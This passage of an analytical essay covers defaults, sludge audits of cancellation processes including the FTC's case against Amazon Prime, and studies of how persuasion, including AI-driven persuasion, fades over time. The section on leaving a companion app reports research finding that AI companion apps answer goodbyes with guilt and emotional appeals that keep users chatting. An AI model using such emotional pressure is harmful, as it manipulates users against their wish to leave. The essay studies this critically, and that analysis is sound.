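If only 5% of employees leave a pension plan, the rest may be content with it, they may keep putting off the form, or they may not know that they are in the plan or that they can leave. Some may have taken the default as advice, as Madrian and Shea suggest, which is sensible if the employer knows what suits them but harmful if it does not. Any of these could explain the low opt-out rate. This is a problem for Sunstein and Thaler's rule of thumb that planners should prefer the arrangement with the fewest opt-outs, since a plan could have few opt-outs because it is hard to understand.

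An employer could learn more by changing the conditions under which people stay. The three main explanations lead to different predictions:

| Why employees stay | Everyone must choose by a deadline | The form becomes shorter | A plain notice explains the plan and the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want the plan | Most choose it | Little change | Little change |
| They put off leaving | Many decline it | More leave, if effort was the obstacle | Little change, unless it prompts them to act |
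| They do not know about the plan or the exit | Many decline it, if the choice is clearly explained | Little change | More leave |

Requiring people to choose shows how many would take the plan if neither answer were the default. In the company that Madrian and Shea studied, 49% joined when they had to opt in and 86% when they had to opt out. Suppose 75% of a third group had said yes when required to answer yes or no. Automatic enrolment would then have kept in a net 11% of employees who would have declined if asked, fewer than the net 26% who would have accepted if asked but whom the opt-in rule kept out. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons with a required choice, so their 27-point average does not measure how many of the extra people wanted what they got.

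To test whether effort is the obstacle, the employer could randomly assign 500 employees a three-minute exit form and another 500 a thirty-minute one. If 20% of the first group leave and only 5% of the second, the longer form is keeping about 15% of employees in the plan, and contentment cannot explain the difference. The assignment has to be random because employees who went looking for a shorter form would already be inclined to leave. If the two rates were nearly equal, the employer still could not conclude that people were content. Some employees may put off even a three-minute form, and those who do not know about the exit will use neither.

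*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found in four experiments that defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or no effect when they had longer. This suggests that some people accept a default because they are in a hurry. But a quarter of the employees at the British firm stayed at 12% even though they had a year to decide, so people who are given more time will not necessarily use it.

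Asking people whether they are satisfied is easier than any of these tests but less informative. Sunstein, in *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, writes that most workers are satisfied with automatic enrolment and with plans that save part of their future pay rises. That may be true, but the law students who valued extra vacation more when they had it by default would probably have said they were satisfied too. It would be more informative to ask employees what they want before they learn which option is the default, and then check whether those who wanted something else get it.

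## How can the cost of declining or leaving be measured?

Timing how long people take to complete an opt-out form measures only part of the burden of leaving. An auditor can also measure how long they spend finding the form and waiting on the phone, and how much they dread opening a letter. Behavioural scientists in government have developed a method for measuring these burdens in public services, and most of it also applies to subscriptions and AI products.

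### Sludge and useful friction

Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to get, refuse or leave something. Thaler used the word in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) for nudging that makes wise decisions harder. In a passage quoted by The Decision Lab, he says sludge can discourage people from doing what is good for them, such as claiming a tax credit, or encourage self-defeating behaviour, such as investing in a deal too good to be true. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he says its two defining characteristics are "Friction and bad intentions".

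Sunstein's definition counts any excessive or unjustified friction as sludge, whatever the intent behind it. A confusing form that a well-meaning official wrote in a hurry is sludge by his definition, but not by the description Thaler gave Quartz. *Sludge and transaction costs* proposes a still broader definition, which covers any aspect of a choice's design that leads people to experience costs. This definition is the easiest to start measuring from, since an auditor can time a form without knowing why it is long. She would usually need internal documents to establish intent.

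She still has to ask whether the friction is justified, because some friction protects people. *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, from the Behavioural Insights Unit of the New South Wales government in Australia, gives the example that nobody should be able to delete all the files on a computer in one click. Chan and Wong's (2023) presentation for the same unit, *Using Behavioural Insights to bust Sludge and support our clients*, adds that friction can curb impulsive decisions and remind people of things. Sunstein, in *Sludge and Ordeals*, also considers friction that protects privacy, gathers useful information or reserves benefits for those who need them most. He thinks these justifications are usually weaker in practice than in principle. The claim that friction reserves benefits for the neediest looks especially doubtful if, as in the subscription fraud case, people in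 poorer areas are less likely to get through the procedure.

Suppose an AI assistant asks users to confirm before it deletes their chat history. If 10,000 users a month each spend three seconds confirming, and an hour of their time is worth $30, the confirmation costs them $250 a month. If it prevents 100 accidental deletions that would each have cost the user $20, it saves them $2,000. A second confirmation screen would cost another $250, and if it caught only five more accidents, it would save just $100. The second screen would therefore be sludge, even though it might look identical to the first, which is useful friction.

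### The steps of an audit

A sludge audit is a structured assessment of the friction in a service. Sunstein proposed the idea, and the New South Wales unit turned it into a method that 16 teams from 14 countries have since used in a programme run with the OECD. According to the OECD's *Spotting the sludge*, auditors begin by listing everything a person does to find a service, start using it and reach a result. An audit of a cancellation should therefore begin before the cancellation page, because the subscriber first has to realise that she is paying and find out where to cancel. People also return to a task after abandoning it, as when someone gives up online and phones a week later.

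The auditors then estimate how long each step takes. For a website, they can also count the clicks, the pages, the options on each page and the pieces of information users must provide. Research Live's *Auditing sludge* recommends finding out how many people drop off and where. This is essential in an audit of leaving because the people who suffer most from a bad procedure may never finish it, so timing only completed cancellations would miss them.

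Some steps are quick but unpleasant. Teams assessing a process score each step against criteria that suit the task, such as gathering documents or navigating a website. OECD's *Fixing frictions* distinguishes four kinds of burden: searching for information, deciding between unclear options, understanding what to do, and emotions such as stigma, stress or a loss of control. Researchers can survey people about all of these, preferably soon after the step and including those who dropped out.

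Auditors also compare different groups of users, since an average can hide a serious problem. A Brazilian official told the OECD that automation handles 97% of the more than 105 million account recovery requests that the government's digital portal receives each year. The other 3% is more than three million requests, and the official says the remaining barriers mainly affect the most vulnerable people.

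In New South Wales, changes to a tree giveaway programme cut the time customers spent by 73%, a saving valued at $213 per order. The percentage is more reliable because the dollar amount depends on how an hour is valued. According to GovLoop's *Drive Better CX Without Breaking Your Budget*, the method uses average industry wages. An advantage of using one rate for everyone is that a low earner's wasted hour counts as much as a high earner's.

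### From minutes to money

The estimated total cost is the minutes spent per user, multiplied by the value of time and the number of users, plus what people lose by giving up. Suppose 10,000 people try to cancel a $15-a-month service, and those who give up at a step have already spent the full time on it.

| Step | Minutes | People who begin it | People who give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cancellation page | 3 | 10,000 | 500 |
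| Log in again | 2 | 9,500 | 300 |
| Read and refuse three offers | 2 | 9,200 | 900 |
| Confirm by phone | 8 | 8,300 | 1,300 |

The procedure takes 15 minutes, and 7,000 people complete it. Together with the 3,000 who give up, they spend 133,800 minutes, or 2,230 hours, which is worth $66,900 at $30 an hour. Suppose also that each person who gives up pays for four more months of a service worth only $5 a month to them. Each loses $40, for a total of $120,000, so the procedure costs users $186,900. The people who give up bear about 72% of this, losing $14,400 worth of time as well as the $120,000.

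If the company removed the phone call, and everyone who had been giving up there finished instead, the cost would fall to $101,700. Removing the call would therefore be the audit's first recommendation. But the company receives $180,000 in further payments from the 3,000 people who give up, so it may see the same table as a reason to keep the call.

The total depends heavily on the assumption about value. If 600 of the 900 people who stopped at the offers had accepted a discount they were happy with, they would have lost nothing by staying, and the total would be $24,000 lower. The auditor can't learn this by counting drop-outs and would have to ask some of them why they stopped.

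### People who never try to leave

The table also omits people who mean to cancel but never start. Asking them whether they could cancel doesn't help much, because people overestimate how likely they are to follow through. In an experiment by the economists Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler, participants thought there was about an 80% chance that they would mail in a form to receive a payment, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference. A simpler form raised the rate to about 54%, while predictions stayed at around 80%.

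Interruptions to a subscription can help show how much inertia keeps people subscribed. When a bank replaces a payment card, for example, some subscribers have to decide whether to enter the new number or let the subscription end. The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used card replacements to estimate how much of sellers' revenue comes from subscriber inertia. If 2% of subscribers cancel in an ordinary month and 8% leave when their card changes, many of the additional 6% probably had little interest in staying.

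The interruption also creates friction. Some people who like the service will put off entering the new number, just as others put off cancelling. Comparing the two months would count them as people who had wanted to leave. Checking how many subscribe again soon afterwards would correct part of this error.

### The way in and the way out

A long exit process is more suspicious when joining is quick. In UChicago News' *How much can you 'nudge' for good?*, Thaler gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel. A company that can take an order and a payment in one click evidently doesn't need a phone call to deal with customers securely, so it needs another reason for requiring one when they leave.

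The ratio also affects who ends up wanting to leave. Suppose two services each take 15 minutes to cancel, which costs a user $7.50 at $30 an hour. One takes 20 minutes to join and the other 20 seconds. Someone who expects to gain $2 from trying a service will not spend $10 worth of time joining the slow one, but she will spend 17 cents' worth joining the quick one. If it disappoints her, canceling a service she barely wanted will take $7.50 worth of her time. The quick service will end up with more users like her, even though both services take equally long to cancel.

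The ratio is a poor test on its own, though. A company can improve it by making the service harder to join, and a service that takes an hour to join and an hour to leave would get a perfect score. Automatic enrolment in a pension takes the employee no time, so the ratio is infinite however short the opt-out form is. Leaving should sometimes take longer than joining, as when someone closes an account that still has money in it. An auditor should report both figures along with the ratio, and ask the organisation to explain a large gap.

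### What the Amazon case shows about counting clicks

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon designed its cancellation process mainly to thwart people who wanted to leave, and that executives slowed or rejected simpler versions because those hurt the company's results. Amazon called the process "Iliad". Courthouse News reports that the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel but only one or two clicks to join, so cancelling took three to six times as many clicks as joining.

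Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, mocks this evidence in *FTC’s Revised Complaint About Amazon Prime Still Doesn’t Hold Water* and does not think that four extra clicks amount to manipulation or coercion. He would have a strong case if time were the only cost. Even if the six clicks took two minutes, that time would be worth $1 at $30 an hour, while Prime cost $14.99 a month.

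But people seem to have reacted as if the process were more of a burden than that. Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process, according to internal documents obtained by Insider. For every 100,000 people who would otherwise have cancelled, that leaves 14,000 still subscribed, who together pay about $210,000 for each extra month. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes at Amazon may explain some of the fall. Some people may also have preferred one of the offers they saw while cancelling. The fall is still better evidence of how hard it was to leave than the number of clicks, because it reflects what subscribers did.

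Later changes to the process are another reason not to rely on click counts. The FTC says Amazon substantially revamped cancellation for at least some subscribers shortly before the lawsuit, but Courthouse News reports that canceling still took five or six clicks. If both accounts are right, most of the improvement was in what people saw between clicks.

Counting clicks is even less useful for measuring the cost of declining Prime at signup. According to the FTC, before shoppers could check out, they had to choose between a prominent orange button that enrolled them and a less conspicuous link that did not, so accepting and refusing each took one click. In one version, the button offered free two-day shipping, and to decline, shoppers had to click a link saying they did not want "fast, free shipping". To detect this kind of pressure, an auditor could ask shoppers a few minutes later whether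 they had joined anything and compare their answers with the company's records. The FTC alleges that Amazon's documents often mentioned "accidental" signups.

Amazon settled the FTC's case for $2.5 billion while maintaining that it had always followed the law (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). According to the law firm Willkie (2025), Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for consumers, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Anyone can count the pages a cancellation takes, but the settlement left the FTC's claim about the purpose of those pages unproven.

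### Leaving a companion or an assistant

Companion apps, in which people chat with an AI character as a friend or partner, can make leaving harder without adding any clicks. Julian De Freitas and colleagues audited how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. Many of the replies used emotional appeals, such as guilt or hints about something the user would miss. In experiments, replies like these kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, and curiosity and anger explained this more than enjoyment did.

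The user can still close the app whenever she likes, so an auditor who checked only the buttons would find nothing wrong. The auditor needs to compare how long users stay after different replies. Suppose a company randomly gives half its users a plain farewell and the other half a plea to stay, and the first group stays for 20 seconds on average and the second for three minutes. The plea has then added 160 seconds. The role of anger in the experiments makes it doubtful that a longer stay means people like the product, though a company could present it that way. A short survey at the end of the chat would help to settle the question.

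Ending a conversation is also different from leaving the product. Someone who wants to leave an AI assistant may need to switch off the memory feature that stores facts about her for later conversations. She may also want the company to delete her data, or to take her history to a competitor herself. An audit should assess each of these separately and check that the user got what she wanted.

| What the user wants | The way in to compare it with | How to check that it worked |
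|---|---|---|
| To switch off memory | The steps to switch it on, or none if it was on from the start | A new conversation shows no use of the stored facts |
| To delete data | The steps to provide the data | The company confirms what it has erased and what it still keeps |
| To move to another assistant | The time the old assistant needed to learn the same things | The new assistant does the user's regular tasks equally well |

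Switching to a new assistant is the hardest of these to time. Downloading a file of old conversations may take two minutes, but the new assistant might not make good use of it. If the old one had picked up 30 facts about the user's work, health and tastes, and she needs two minutes to explain each to the new one, the move takes an hour. She will probably spend that hour in short stretches, because she will notice most gaps only when the new assistant gets something wrong. An auditor should therefore follow people for several weeks after they switch.

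### Attachment and lost skill

Someone who has talked to a companion app every evening for a year may be able to delete it in one click but still find that very painful. An emotional score for the deletion page would miss most of the pain, which comes later. The pain is also not necessarily sludge. Moving away from a good friend hurts too, and nobody would call the friendship an obstacle. An auditor can reasonably object to guilt-inducing farewells, because they make leaving more painful without improving the companionship. Deciding how much the attachment itself should count against the app is much harder.

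Lost skill is easier to measure if someone starts measuring early enough. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework in which practice builds ability and people come to prefer activities they find easy. A person who lets an assistant write all her letters gets less practice, may become slower at writing and may then like it less. Each change gives her another reason to keep using the assistant.

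Suppose a woman could write a letter in an hour when she subscribed to a writing assistant, but a year later needs 90 minutes without it. If she cancels, writes three letters a week and steadily regains her speed over eight weeks, she loses an average of 15 minutes on each of 24 letters. The total is six hours, worth $180 at $30 an hour, even if cancelling takes only a minute. An auditor would need to have timed her when she subscribed, and to compare her with similar people who had no assistant, since she might have become slower anyway.

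Changes in what a person wants are harder to measure, because an audit of leaving looks for people who want to leave and cannot. Franklin and colleagues suggest widening sludge audits to cover the mechanisms that change preferences, and removing those that conflict with people's preferences about how their preferences form. An auditor could ask new users of a companion app which changes in themselves they would welcome, and return to their answers a year later. A man might say that he would be glad to become more confident with strangers but would hate to prefer the app to his friends. A year later, he might prefer the app and have no wish to cancel. His earlier answer would not prove that the change was bad, since he may have been wrong about what he would come to value. But without that answer, the audit would show only that he was satisfied and could leave in one click.

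## How fast does persuasion fade, and can it grow instead?

The voter's new support for the congestion charge may weaken with time. If most changes of opinion faded within days, resisting them would matter less, because people would soon return to their earlier views. Researchers have studied how long such changes last, using films, newspaper articles, television advertisements and doorstep conversations. Some effects disappeared within a week, others lasted for months, and in a few experiments the effect grew.

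### How researchers measure what is left

A typical experiment assigns people at random to receive a message or not, surveys both groups straight afterwards, and surveys the same people again days or weeks later. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, measures persistence by dividing the later difference between the groups by the earlier one. This is the retained share:

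retained share = (persuaded group − control group, later) / (persuaded group − control group, at first)

Suppose that straight after the message, support for the charge averages 54 out of 100 in the persuaded group and 42 in the control group. A month later, the averages are 50 and 44. The effect has fallen from 12 points to 6, so the retained share is 50%. Someone who ignored the later control group would compare 50 with the original 42 and think 8 of the 12 points were left.

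The retained share describes groups, so it can mislead about individuals. Coppock imagines an experiment in which half the participants change their minds at once and then change back, while the other half change only later. The retained share would be 100%, although nobody held the new opinion at both surveys. The ratio also becomes unstable when the immediate effect is close to zero.

The share of an effect that remains is still more informative than whether the later effect is statistically significant. In an experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson that Coppock describes, one way of framing a bill raised support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and ten days later the effect was 0.41 points. Only about half the sample answered the second survey, so the later figure was not significantly different from zero, but it was not significantly different from 0.71 either. Saying that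 the effect "did not persist" would leave out the best estimate, which is that 58% of it remained.

Drop-out can distort the share as well as make it imprecise. Suppose a message moves half of its readers by 20 points and the rest not at all, for an average of 10. If everyone it moved answers the second survey but only half of the others do, the average among those who return will be about 13, even if nobody's opinion has changed between surveys. Coppock avoids this by calculating both effects only for people who answered both times, but he has to assume that the message did not influence who came back. If some opponents skipped the second survey because the message annoyed them, the treatment and control groups would no longer be comparable.

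People may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which would make an effect look more durable than it is. In some experiments, Coppock changed the layout of the answer options between surveys, and this made a negligible difference. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, surveyed some participants only at the later date, so those participants had no earlier answer to repeat. Their opinions closely matched those of participants who had answered twice.

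Participants' wish to please the researcher can bias the retained share in either direction. If they feel this wish only right after the message, the measured immediate effect is too large and the retained share too small. If they still remember weeks later what the researcher seemed to want, the retained share is too large. One remedy is to hide the connection between the message and the survey. Broockman and Kalla (2016) did this by placing a few relevant questions among dozens of unrelated ones in what looked like a general opinion poll.

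In Coppock's 18 experiments, most of them with online workers, an average of 44% of the initial effect remained after about ten days, but the share varied widely. Participants who saw research on whether capital punishment deters crime retained 93% of the effect, while a strong effect from framing gun control as a matter of safety or of rights disappeared. Initially large effects did not last better than small ones.

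### The shape of the decline

The simplest model of fading is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same proportion of its remaining size in every period. If E(0) is the immediate effect and h is the half-life, the time it takes to lose half, the effect after t days is

E(t) = E(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

An effect of 12 points with a half-life of ten days falls to 6 points after ten days, 3 after twenty and 1.5 after thirty. Some writers use the equivalent form E(0) × e^(−λt), where the half-life is about 0.693/λ.

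One of Coppock's experiments does not fit this model. Participants read newspaper opinion pieces on five policy topics and answered questions immediately, after ten days and after thirty days. The retained share was 52% at ten days and 50% at thirty, whereas exponential decay at the rate of the first ten days would have left about 14% at thirty.

A better model for these results divides the effect into a part that lasts and a part that fades. If p is the lasting part,

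E(t) = E(0) × [p + (1 − p) × (1/2)^(t/h)]

If half the effect lasts (p = 50%) and the rest has a half-life of two days, 75% of the effect remains after two days, 52% after ten and 50% after thirty. Two follow-up surveys are too few to estimate the half-life precisely, and "lasting" means only that the effect lasted a month. But the model explains how an effect on opinion can shrink quickly at first and then hardly change.

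This mixture could arise in several ways. Coppock suggests that people give a new argument too much weight when they have just read it, then give it less, even though they still remember it. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) suggests that most people form an opinion from whatever they can recall when asked, while a minority update a stored opinion as each message arrives. The minority can therefore stay persuaded after they forget the message, while the others stay persuaded only as long as they remember it.

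Hill and colleagues studied advertising in the 2000 American presidential election. They matched about 12,000 survey respondents, interviewed on different days, to the advertisements shown in their areas before each interview. Per viewing, advertisements shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of those shown in the previous six weeks. The campaigns chose where to advertise, so this was not an experiment, but the researchers found no such effect among respondents who reported watching no television news.

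The half-life they estimated depended heavily on the type of curve. It was 11 days with exponential decay but only two days with a power curve, in which the proportion lost each day gets smaller over time. The table compares an exponential curve with an 11-day half-life and a power curve, (1 + t)^(−0.62), with their estimated exponent.

| Days since the advertisement | Left on the exponential curve | Left on the power curve |
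|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 51% |
| 11 | 50% | 21% |
| 42 | 7% | 10% |

The curves are nearly the same after six weeks but differ greatly in the first two, when many people would be making up their minds. The power curve fitted slightly better, as did another curve that falls fast and levels off, and Hill and colleagues put the half-life at about four days overall. In the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House, they estimated a half-life of one to two days and found no lasting effect, though few of those campaigns had advertised early enough for one to be detected.

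### Television advertisements and doorstep conversations

An experiment in Texas found equally rapid fading without relying on the campaigns' own choices about when and how much to advertise. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with about $2 million of advertising for Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign in early 2006. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, they randomised the start date and volume of television advertising in 18 media markets and surveyed voters by telephone every day. Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran, but the effect in the following week was −0.17 points, practically zero.

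Broockman and Kalla found a much more durable effect. In Miami, 56 canvassers knocked on the doors of voters who had already answered an online survey. In conversations of about ten minutes, they discussed prejudice against transgender people with some voters and, as a comparison, recycling with others. In the conversations about prejudice, they asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect it with what transgender people experience.

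The 501 people who came to the door received follow-up surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. Those who had talked about prejudice were more accepting of transgender people in every survey. On a scale of how warmly people feel toward a group, the difference was about 10 points.

During the six-week survey, the researchers also showed these voters an attack advertisement against laws protecting transgender people from discrimination. Support for such a law fell immediately in both groups but had recovered by the three-month survey. The gap the conversations had produced between the groups remained. On a scale from −3 to +3, it was 0.36 points before the advertisement, 0.40 immediately after it and 0.30 at three months. These estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign of the collapse seen with television advertising in Texas.

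One possible reason is what each message gave people to remember. Perry's main advertisement, which showed sweeping landscapes and appealed to pride in Texas, may have given viewers little to use later when thinking about him. Coppock models an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. A message that only emphasizes a familiar consideration raises its weight temporarily, whereas new information adds a consideration that may last. He sorted his 18 experiments by how well he expected their effects to persist, mainly on this basis. After ten days, 18% of the effect remained where he expected weak persistence, compared with 58% where he expected strong persistence.

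This does not fully explain the canvassing result, since the voters drew mainly on their own experience. The canvassers may have helped voters apply something they already knew to a new subject, and had them do much of the thinking themselves. Broockman and Kalla designed the conversations with both ideas in mind, but they say they cannot tell from their experiment whether either one made the effect last.

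The setting may also affect how long persuasion lasts. Voters hear about candidates constantly during a campaign, so any one message soon has to compete with others. In Miami, the attack advertisement provided that competition only once. A doorstep conversation doesn't guarantee lasting persuasion either, and Kalla and Broockman warn in a brief for campaigns that voters often forget early persuasion efforts by Election Day.

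Part of the difference could come from when the surveys began. Gerber and colleagues surveyed voters while the advertisements were running, but the first survey in Miami came three days after the conversation. Any fading before then was not measured, so the Miami results show how long the remaining effect lasted but not what share of the immediate effect voters retained.

### The sleeper effect

Persuasion sometimes seems to grow with time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues studied how the US Army's *Why We Fight* films influenced soldiers' opinions. They surveyed soldiers either five days or nine weeks after a showing. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. Hovland and colleagues called this a sleeper effect, and one of their explanations was that soldiers forgot the source sooner than the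 information itself.

If that is right, a distrusted source should weaken a message's influence only temporarily. Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this in 1951 by attributing messages to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) recounts that messages from trusted sources persuaded more at first but lost influence, while those from distrusted sources kept theirs or gained slightly. Yet most participants could still name the source, so they had not simply forgotten it. Hovland and Weiss proposed instead that the link between message and source weakens, so that a person can recall a claim without thinking of who made it.

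The gap between a trusted and a distrusted source can shrink without the distrusted message becoming more persuasive. Suppose a message raises support, relative to a control group, by 12 points when people trust its source and by 4 when they don't, and a month later the effect is 4 points in both groups. Psychologists call this a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, the distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time, so its effect might grow from 4 points to 8. Only the absolute effect is growth, but the relative effect also matters because, after a month, people who had a reason to be suspicious are no better protected than everyone else.

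Gillig and Greenwald argued that nobody had properly demonstrated the absolute version. Hovland's wartime result came from a subset of the opinion questions, chosen without a rule stated in advance, and later researchers had reported sleeper effects based on a shrinking gap. Gillig and Greenwald ran seven experiments with 656 participants. They presented arguments against the widespread use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or for large doses of vitamin C, and gave participants a reason to distrust them. They told some participants that the speaker was a "nature therapist" and others that the content was not necessarily factual.

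Agreement did not rise over the next 10 to 14 days, although the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting an increase as small as half a point on the 15-point scale. When the same messages came from a trusted source, agreement fell significantly among participants who had no counterarguments ready. That decline alone could explain the shrinking gap. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that if the sleeper effect exists, they did not know where to find it.

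In 1978, Charles Gruder and colleagues proposed three conditions for an absolute sleeper effect. The message must be persuasive by itself, the reason to distrust it must completely suppress its influence at first, and people must stop associating the two while the message still has some force. The researchers obtained the effect when they met these conditions and did not when they failed to meet them.

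Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, then ran 17 experiments to find a procedure that produces the sleeper effect. The procedure worked best when participants noted the important arguments, learned only afterwards that they should distrust the message, and immediately rated how trustworthy the source was. One experiment produced a clear increase in persuasion, but a near-exact repetition found almost none. All the delays in the first 16 experiments fell within a single computer session, so the best evidence over a longer period is the last experiment, which repeated Gruder's study over six weeks.

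Pratkanis and colleagues explain the effect by differential decay. The message and the reason to distrust it push opinion in opposite directions with about equal force, but the push from the distrust fades sooner. In a simple version, each push might start at 12 points, with the message's halving every 20 days and the distrust's every five.

| Days after the message | Push from the message | Push from the distrust | Net effect |
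|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | −12.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 10.1 | −6.0 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 7.1 | −1.5 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The effect grows for about two weeks and then declines as the message fades too, so a sleeper effect need not be permanent. The explanation also fits the fact that order matters, since people tend to keep what they learn first for longer than what they learn last.

In their meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that delayed increases in persuasion were more likely when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong initial impact. The increases were larger when the reason for distrust came after the message, and when people were better able or more motivated to think about the message. So attentive people are also susceptible, perhaps more so because they remember the arguments.

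Sleeper effects are probably uncommon because they require demanding conditions. None of Coppock's 18 experiments had an effect that was absent at first and significant later, although he grants that the required conditions were probably missing. Changing a survey question can also produce what looks like a sleeper effect. In the Miami study, the conversations seemed to make no difference to support for the anti-discrimination law at three days or three weeks, but seemed to increase it at six weeks. The researchers had added a definition of "transgender" to the question before the six-week survey, so the increase may not mean that anyone's opinion changed.

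### Votes and payments that come before the fading

A temporary change of opinion can have permanent results if the person acts on it before it fades. Hill and colleagues tested this with county-level votes from the 2000 election. Advertisements shown the day before the vote had about 28 times the effect, per viewing, of those shown in the previous 42 days. Many voters were acting on opinions they would soon have lost.

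In 2006, Deborah Pryce, a Republican member of the House from Ohio, advertised far more than her opponent in the last week of the campaign and won by less than one percentage point. Hill and colleagues estimate that an advantage of that size would have been worth about 2.2 points, with a wide margin of error. The effect on opinion would have mostly vanished within days, but the winner held the seat for two years.

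Fading therefore protects people more when the decision is further away. If the congestion-charge voter's 12-point change has a half-life of ten days, about 11 points remain for a referendum held the next day, and less than one for a referendum held 40 days later. A persuader who knows this can wait until just before the deadline, as Hill and colleagues advise candidates with little money to do.

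Payments are similar, except that the law can sometimes delay when they become final. People have three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller, which gives the seller's influence some time to weaken. If that influence has a half-life of one day, about 13% of it would be left after three days, but with a half-life of four days about 59% would. Sales talk may not fade at the same rate as political advertising, so a legislator would need to know how fast sales talk itself fades to choose the length of the period well.

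The sleeper effect creates the opposite problem for anyone checking whether an influence is harmless, because the influence may appear only later. If the congestion-charge voter learns after her conversation that a campaign group built the AI system, she may dismiss what it told her. A survey that evening would find no effect, and by most accounts she would have resisted easily. Three weeks later, though, she might remember the claims about traffic without thinking of the group. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the same concern about warning labels on false news stories, because a reader may later see the story without its label.

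In an experiment that Herbert Kelman and Hovland published in 1953, reminding people of the source at the time of the later survey brought back the difference between trusted and distrusted sources. A disclosure shortly before the referendum might therefore help the voter more than one on the day of the conversation. To find out whether the voter was still discounting the claims, a researcher would also have to survey her shortly before the referendum and compare her with similar voters who never had the conversation.

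## How long do changes of mind produced by AI conversations last?

The voter changed her mind while talking to an AI system, so follow-up studies of AI conversations are a better guide to her case than studies of television advertisements. Only a few research teams have gone back to the same people weeks or months later. Their results range from no fading to the loss of more than four-fifths of the effect.

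### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The first well-known follow-up concerned conspiracy theories, which are reputedly very hard to dislodge. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they lacked compelling evidence or did not address people's own reasons. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. An AI system summarised the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The system then argued against the belief, and the participant rated the same sentence again.

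According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64. The effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

Phelan has since reported, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that some published values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset, and that the article and the published analysis inconsistently applied the screening criteria, which determine who counts as a believer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Data from*, an archive of corrected data, still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained two months later.

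*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides further evidence for the immediate effect. The researchers ran new experiments with 2,193 Americans, using GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect survived when they warned people that the system would try to change their minds, when they halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the system to persuade without facts or arguments. But they mainly measured the effect straight after the conversation, so these experiments provide little evidence about the two-month figure.

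A conversation that changes how people think about conspiracies in general might also affect what they believe about later events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people for the first experiment and 1,042 for the second. In both, a conversation with an AI system lowered belief in the participant's conspiracy theory by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

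Two months after the first experiment, police found a gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 872 people returned about a month later. The conversation had almost no effect on their beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. It lowered their general belief in conspiracies by 3.3 points, which was barely statistically significant.

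In the Kirk follow-up, Costello and colleagues also checked whether the people whose beliefs had changed most in the conversation were less conspiratorial a month later. They treat this "persistence analysis" as only suggestive, because the people who changed most may differ from the rest. Someone unusually open to evidence, for example, might change more during the conversation and also be slower to suspect a plot in the next news story. Neither follow-up measures what share of the original change lasted, because the later questions were about different events.

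### Political attitudes after one month and after ten

Changes in people's opinions about policy fade more than the conspiracy result suggests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments with 76,977 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with an AI system instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

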